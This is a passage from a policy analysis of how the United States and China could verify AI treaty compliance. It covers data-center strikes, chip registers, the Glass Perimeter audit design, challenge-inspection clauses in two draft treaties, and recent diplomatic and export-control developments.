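The newspaper also misused a quotation from Stokes. He had said that policymakers once learned about nuclear weapons and worked backwards "from the science to the policy implications", and that they should do the same with AI. *Global Times* presented the phrase as an admission that his report had always been meant to influence policy.

The editorial is good evidence that talk of strikes gives Chinese critics of the United States useful material, but weak evidence of what China's leaders think, and weaker still of how they would respond to an actual inspection. *Global Times* writes partly to stir up its readers, and the same editorial called for open international cooperation on AI. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was much calmer in a paper arguing that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks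 with the United States. Later in September, after Presidents Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents.

The editorial could still make inspections harder to arrange. If B's public has heard that A wants to bomb B's data centers, B's leaders will have more trouble justifying letting A's inspectors in. Their opponents could ask whether the inspectors had really come to choose targets rather than count chips.

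### Attacks on data centers in the Gulf

Iran had already attacked data centers when Stokes's study came out, striking Amazon's facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones the day after the 2026 war began. Georgia Tech lists two other incidents. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a data center of Iran's state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11, and Iranian state media claimed an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2.

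The military effect of the attacks on Amazon is uncertain. TechRadar wrote that they had knocked American warfighting capabilities offline, but The Intercept (2026), reporting less than three weeks after the attacks, found it unclear whether the damaged sites did any military work or whether losing them had hindered American, Israeli or allied forces. Unless better evidence has since emerged, A should not count on crippling a rival's armed forces by damaging a few buildings.

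Iran may have had other aims. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* suggests that Iran wanted to disrupt the world economy, attract attention and hit a symbol of US-Gulf cooperation. Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates, so the data centers may have been only a few targets among many.

An attack made on suspicion would differ from Iran's. Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether a data center was worth starting a war over. It also did not need to know what the chips were computing, because an ordinary commercial cloud was a good target for an attack meant to cause economic shock. If A bombed B's facility to stop a dangerous training run and the facility turned out to be an ordinary cloud, the attack would fail at its only purpose.

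The Gulf attacks also provide little evidence about retaliation. The United States was bombing Iran before the drones hit Amazon's data centers and continued afterwards, so nobody can isolate its response to those strikes. The data centers belonged to an American company, but they were in small countries without nuclear weapons. As the Modern War Institute observes, most American and Chinese data centers are inside their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. To hit one, A would have to send missiles or aircraft into the territory of a nuclear power, whose leaders would have only minutes to work out the target.

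## Draft rules and methods for agreed inspection of AI facilities

Inspectors might find out what the chips in B's data center had been computing, which A could not learn by bombing it. But B will admit them only if they can do so without taking its model, its customers' data or its military plans. Researchers have designed methods for doing this and have drafted treaties that would use them. Most of the tools exist, but engineers still have to combine them into a system that two rivals would trust.

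### Checking a data center without taking its secrets

Counting the chips is the simplest check. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), would create an international agency to do it. Each country would have 120 days to give the agency a register of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency had certified its destruction, so B could not report chips as scrap and install them elsewhere.

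Inspectors can check a random sample of serial numbers instead of reading every one. If 1 percent of the chips on the register are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The same sample size works equally well for 10,000 chips or a million, and A learns little about B's work from the check. But sampling the register cannot reveal a chip that B never registered.

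Sealed cameras can watch the doors and loading bays between visits, as they do at nuclear sites. They would show somebody removing a rack of servers, but not what the servers had computed. To monitor computation, *Article VII* of the book's treaty lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic. The power meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated would provide one of these measurements. The agency could also limit how fast the chips exchange data. Chips need much less of this traffic to answer users' questions than to train a large model, so a slow enough network would obstruct training while still letting the chips answer questions.

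Inspectors can also check B's account of a computation by repeating part of it. Suppose B declares a 54-day training run, the same length as Meta's Llama 3 run, and the inspectors divide it into 1,296 one-hour segments. If B lied about 5 percent of the segments, repeating 59 randomly chosen segments would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one lie. This would add less than 5 percent to the total computation, but it would occupy the whole cluster, or another just as large, for two and a half days. B's engineers would also have to make the training exactly repeatable, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results.

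### The Glass Perimeter

Any device that A installs in B's network could be a spying tool, and any device that B supplies could lie to A. Naci Cankaya has drafted a design meant to avoid both problems, which *If you can't trust then verify* explains under the name "Glass Perimeter". It would work as follows:

1. All data leaving the building passes through an optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends an identical copy of the light signal to a computer owned by A. The splitter has no electronics, so A cannot use it to reach into B's network.
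2. A's computer calculates a hash of each output. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file, but does not reveal what the file contains.
3. A's computer gives the hash to B, which checks that the message contains nothing else and forwards it to A's analysts at home.
4. The analysts choose some outputs to audit. B copies the original question and the model's weights into a sealed room at the data center, where computers belonging to both sides repeat the calculation.
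5. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

If a share *p* of the outputs breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. So after 300 clean audits, A can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the outputs broke the rules. After 10,000 clean audits, that limit drops to 0.03 percent.

This assurance covers only the outputs that pass through the splitters. A would still need the chip register, the cameras and a search for extra cables to be sure that B had not connected some of its chips to another line. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* outlines a similar design, in which network taps record the evidence and isolated computers evaluate it. B would commit to its records before learning which ones A would audit, so it could not alter any damaging ones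 afterwards.

Cankaya designed the system mainly for finished models answering questions, but A is worried about training. A training run can go for long stretches without producing anything an auditor could check, and the chips depend on one another's results throughout, so repeating even a short stretch could require the entire data center. The explainer speculates that newer training methods could help by dividing the chips into "islands" that exchange results only occasionally. Auditors could then repeat one island's work and leave the rest running. But if B adopted these methods, they would also undermine one of A's simplest controls, a limit on network speed, because the islands need much less traffic between them.

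### A data center that both sides trust

Some checks need more computing power than a sealed room can hold. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues for the University of Oxford's Martin School, describes a scheme that pairs special-purpose hardware in ordinary data centers with a separate data center that both sides have verified. B could send sensitive records to the verified center, and an agreed program would examine them and report only whether they complied.

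Cryptographers have worked on this problem for decades. As Lawfare explains, B can run an agreed program on private data and prove to A that it used the right program and data, without showing A the data. The network-tap proposal would use isolated computers to check the evidence for now, with one such cryptographic technique, zero-knowledge proofs, as a backup to adopt if it matures.

The main difficulty with a joint data center is trusting its chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical makeup of tiny regions, which adds no circuits for an inspector to see. The Glass Perimeter explainer therefore concludes that relying on chips both sides trust probably won't work. Cankaya proposes instead that each side run the audit on its own computer and compare the answers. A joint data center could do the same on a larger scale, but everything would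 have to be bought twice.

| Method | What it could tell A | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and serial numbers | Whether declared chips are where B says | Usable now |
| Sealed cameras | Whether anyone moves equipment between visits | Usable now |
| Power meter | Whether a site is training a model | Worked in simulation |
| Network taps with random audits | Whether finished models are doing only permitted work | Parts exist, system still in development |
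| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether B trained what it declared | Needs exactly repeatable training |
| Security features in the chips | What the chips are doing, without a visit | Early stage |
| Jointly trusted data center | Whether secret records comply | Still to be built |

### Using people until the technology is ready

An agreement is still possible before these methods are finished. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access, such as physical inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. For example, if A can't rely on the location data a chip provides, it can send someone to check where the chip is.

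Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied this idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, while engineers develop tamper-resistant features that would allow fewer visits. The book's treaty adds that if the agency cannot tell whether a cluster complies with the rules, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors check that it stays off. They could make that check today with little more than a power meter and a camera.

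B would have to reveal secrets to make this substitution, which is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman modeled. An inspector walking the halls sees far more than a tap that outputs only hashes would reveal. B would also earn nothing from a cluster while it was switched off. Scher and Thiergart are right that governments could start before the technology is ready, but early inspections would be the most intrusive and would take place when the two governments trusted each other least.

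### Two draft treaties

The book's treaty and the institute's agreement share much of their text. Both prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, although the limit could change. The limit is very strict, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as many operations. Both also ban large groups of chips outside monitored facilities, so an undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever it was computing.

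Under *Article X* of the book's treaty, a country with credible information about dangerous AI activity can ask the agency for a challenge inspection. The agency's council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. A majority must approve the inspection, and no member has a veto. The host then has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, who may report only what is relevant to the treaty. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

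Getting an inspection approved would be harder than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object. But the quota is much larger than the Stockholm Document's three visits a year. If A's alarms were right 30 percent of the time, 20 inspections would find about six secret clusters and clear the other 14 sites.

The institute's agreement, published in November 2025, keeps the 24 hours, the mutually approved inspectors and the limit of 20. The main change is that its council, which initially has only the United States and China as members, must approve each inspection by consensus. Either country could apparently block an inspection of its own data centers, which are the ones the other would most want to see.

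The draft agreement partly makes up for this by having the United States and China also run independent verification. The agreement's technical body must give both countries everything it collects, unfiltered. That would help A while B was cooperating with routine monitoring, but it would help much less with a building that B had never declared.

The book's voting rule is better at getting inspectors into facilities, which probably makes it harder to get the United States or China to sign. The United States already reserves the right to refuse chemical inspections, and it would have to think hard before letting eight other governments send inspectors into its most valuable data centers. The institute's rule is easier to accept because governments would have to concede less.

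### Refusal, nonmembers and the use of force

Under both drafts, a host that kept inspectors out would breach its duty to grant access, though neither inspection article sets a penalty for this. The council could then order more monitoring, make the host give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what both drafts call "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizing chips and military strikes.

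A country that never joined would have no duty to admit inspectors. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips in most cases, and could work together to monitor it or take Protective Actions against it. Under the book's treaty, a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters under supervision before leaving. It could still face Protective Actions afterwards.

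Both drafts describe force as a last resort. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish the attack's purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The attacker may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that meets these conditions, and the council reviews it afterwards.

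The institute defends writing down rules for the use of force, arguing that the threat of force is central to making the agreement work and that explicit rules make it harder to abuse. Explicit rules are better than an unwritten threat, but these have a serious gap. A needs the council's approval to inspect B's building but not to bomb it, and under the institute's agreement B could veto the inspection but not the strike. The drafts also do not list a challenge inspection among the steps to try before force. They could easily require one, except in an emergency, and treat a refusal as part of the evidence.

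The promise not to retaliate is also weak. After an attack, B would almost certainly say that the promise did not apply because the evidence was poor or the damage disproportionate. A country outside the treaty would not have made the promise. Both drafts base the right to attack on self-defense under the UN Charter, which requires the broadest and most disputed reading of Article 51. A treaty cannot settle that dispute by itself, because the Charter's obligations override those of any other agreement.

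### A suspected cluster, hour by hour

Suppose A and B have joined the book's treaty. A's infrared satellite images show warm chillers beside a warehouse that is missing from B's register. A supplier's employee reports that 4,000 H100 chips arrived there last month. A thinks there is a 30 percent chance the report is true.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A notifies B, the head of the agency and the council |
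| 36 | Deadline for B to acknowledge the complaint |
| 120 | Deadline for B to explain. B says the building is a cryptocurrency mine |
| 121 | A is not convinced and requests a challenge inspection |
| 144 | The council approves it by nine votes to five, with one abstention. Officials begin watching the site and searching vehicles that leave |
| 168 | Deadline for B to let the inspectors in |

The treaty sets the deadlines at hours 36 and 120 and the 24-hour period for access. It sets no deadline for the council's vote, so the one day allowed for it is an assumption.

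Once inside, the inspectors can fairly easily tell bitcoin-mining machines from servers full of H100s without reading any data, because the two look quite different. If they find the H100s, B has broken the treaty. They may not be able to learn what the chips were computing, because B has had plenty of time to erase the evidence. The treaty lets officials search trucks, but the article on challenge inspections does not mention the site's network connection. B could send a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit line in under half an hour.

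A week is also long enough for a training run that the treaty forbids. Running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, 4,000 H100s would take about 7.3 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If B started a run on the day A complained, it would be nearly at the limit when the inspectors entered. A cluster as large as Huawei's at Hohhot could reach the limit in under nine hours, well within the 24 hours B has to let inspectors in. Inspections on these deadlines can therefore find hidden chips, but can't be relied on to stop a forbidden run in time.

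A could save five days by going straight to the council, which the treaty seems to allow. The inspectors would then arrive after about 48 hours, by which time the 4,000 chips would have done about 27 percent of the forbidden computation. The drafters gave B five days to explain itself, half the maximum under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and suggested that even this might be too long.

### Where a false accusation ends

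If A is wrong, the procedure gives it several chances to find out without anyone breaking into B's network or threatening to bomb B. B can answer the complaint before the council votes, perhaps by producing the invoices for its mining machines. If A still isn't satisfied, it has to persuade a majority of the council, which may ask it for more information. An inspection would inconvenience B, but if the inspectors find only mining machines, they report that to the council and leave.

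A clean inspection reassures A less if B had more warning. The 4,000 chips would fill about 500 servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms. Nobody has the right to search B's trucks until hour 144, so a guilty B would have six days to move the servers. If B had a 40 percent chance of moving them in time, a clean inspection would lower A's estimate of the chance that B is guilty from 30 percent to 15 percent. If A had gone straight to the council and B had only a 5 percent chance of moving them in time, a clean inspection would lower the estimate to 2 percent. Both figures are below the 20 percent at which a strike became better than doing nothing in the earlier example. Asking first is more polite and spares innocent countries some inspections, but it leaves A less sure that B is innocent.

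The procedure can still fail if A drops its request rather than reveal its source, if B's friends win the vote, or if B objects to every inspector A proposes. The drafters foresaw the last problem and want the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, but they set no rule for what happens if the two governments can't agree on a team.

The worst outcome is a refusal by B at hour 168. A would grow more suspicious, even though B might only be protecting a military secret, and the treaty would point A toward sanctions or force. Under the institute's agreement, B could cause the same deadlock at hour 144 by withholding its vote. The fast procedure is meant to persuade countries to wait for a ruling before they attack, but in a deadlock A could wait indefinitely without getting one.

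### How far governments have gone

The United States and China have agreed on some principles for AI, but the public accounts of their talks mention no inspections. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The statement was useful, but it gave neither government a way to verify the other's compliance.

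On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he described this as a communication channel rather than a treaty. Less than a week later, at the Trump-Xi summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up such a channel and scheduled AI talks for November.

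An incident channel would let A ask about a suspicious data center without making a public accusation, but A could not use it to verify the reply. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His remarks are a reason to expect little enthusiasm in Washington for reciprocal inspections.

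Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access and verification could disrupt even talks on AI safety. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao, interviewed by The Indian Express, expects cooperation to start with incident reports, uncontrollable AI agents, and misuse by criminals or other nonstate groups. Rivals can work on all three without entering each other's laboratories.

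Another obstacle, according to Zhao, is that China's current rules do not give independent evaluators continuing access to a model during training, although regulators can examine a company's training data and algorithms. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, has proposed such access, but US regulation did not include it when Zhao spoke. A government that has not yet sent independent evaluators into its own laboratories has little experience to draw on when it negotiates visits by a rival's evaluators.

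Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, quoted Xi as saying, more generally, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

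A promise to have humans make military decisions would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because an officer could approve every strike during an inspection and let the software decide the next day. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed rules on AI in weapons, which would require inspectors to look inside the weapons, would face severe political obstacles.

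### Britain's proposed compact

Britain's plan comes a little closer to verification. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, checks on developers by independent experts, and public benefit. The checks on developers are a form of verification, but as described so far, the experts would look at how companies manage their risks. They would not involve one government inspecting another's secret project.

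Burnham wants leaders to agree on the compact in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027, and Britain's AI Security Institute will first propose technical standards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Few people know what form the compact will take, and it will need American and Chinese support, the Greek news site Enikos reported in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

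The technical standards may matter more than the compact. If British experts worked out how to audit a training run without copying the model, A and B could use the method later, even if the G20 agreed on nothing.

### Checking chips after their sale

The United States already has a practical reason to want inspections in China, because it allows American companies to sell some AI chips there. Records released by a congressional committee show approval for sales of about 880,000 chips less advanced than Nvidia's best, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). If all were Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100, they would have roughly the computing power of eleven Hohhot sites. Deliveries may be much smaller, since Bessent said in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200.

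The rule for these sales, published in January (*Federal Register*, 2026), lets officials approve licenses case by case. According to the law firm Finnegan, a seller must certify that American buyers have enough supply, that nobody will divert the chips, that shipments to China and Macau stay under a 50 percent cap, and that it has investigated its customer. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. This verifies the chips before they leave, but it cannot show who uses them in China or for what.

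The rule's weak point is its reliance on what customers say. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China* points out that the rule does not explain how American officials could reliably check what Chinese buyers tell them. A *New York Times* investigation, described in Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, found empty offices at the addresses of two approved buyers. Both companies were supposed to build the chips into servers for other customers, whose names were unclear. The empty offices suggest that nobody had checked the buyers very carefully, though they don't prove that anyone diverted chips.

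In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In June 2025 they carried out an on-site check with the Singaporean authorities and interviewed a Megaspeed executive, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. A would want this kind of agreed inspection, but Singapore's government is friendly, and the visit came at least five months after the investigation opened.

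Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. In Johor, Malaysia, they lease about 65 percent of data center capacity. American rules issued in mid-November require overseas data centers that serve customers in certain countries to identify who is using the chips. The Korea Times reports that Nvidia plans to require a tracking tool at some AI data centers outside the United States. DeepSeek's suppliers reportedly moved chips after they had passed inspection, which tracking would address. Tracking would not show what a chip was computing or cover the chips China makes itself, which the Hohhot site uses.

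### A paper from both sides

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study published on November 24, 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) from the United States, Britain and China examine how the US and China could check each other's promises about AI. They start from past cooperation between the two countries and ask how broad goals could become specific claims that someone can check. For example, "Keep AI under human control" is too vague to inspect, but an inspector could check a claim such as "this cluster trained no model above the limit last month."

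They discuss three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and regard them as complementary. The methods described above fall into roughly the same groups. Inspectors and auditors provide oversight, repeated calculations and cryptography can provide proof, and chip features and network taps are part of a data center's infrastructure. Combining them would make cheating harder, since B would have to deceive the people, falsify the calculations and tamper with the equipment, all without being detected.

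Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon this could happen. The methods are at different stages of development, and governments and companies would have to help test them to find out which ones both countries could accept. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two sides could conduct this research in a way both trust. The dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk suggests why that matters, since Washington and Moscow were still arguing about it after their treaty took effect. A and B could work through such disagreements now, using a test cluster that holds no secrets.
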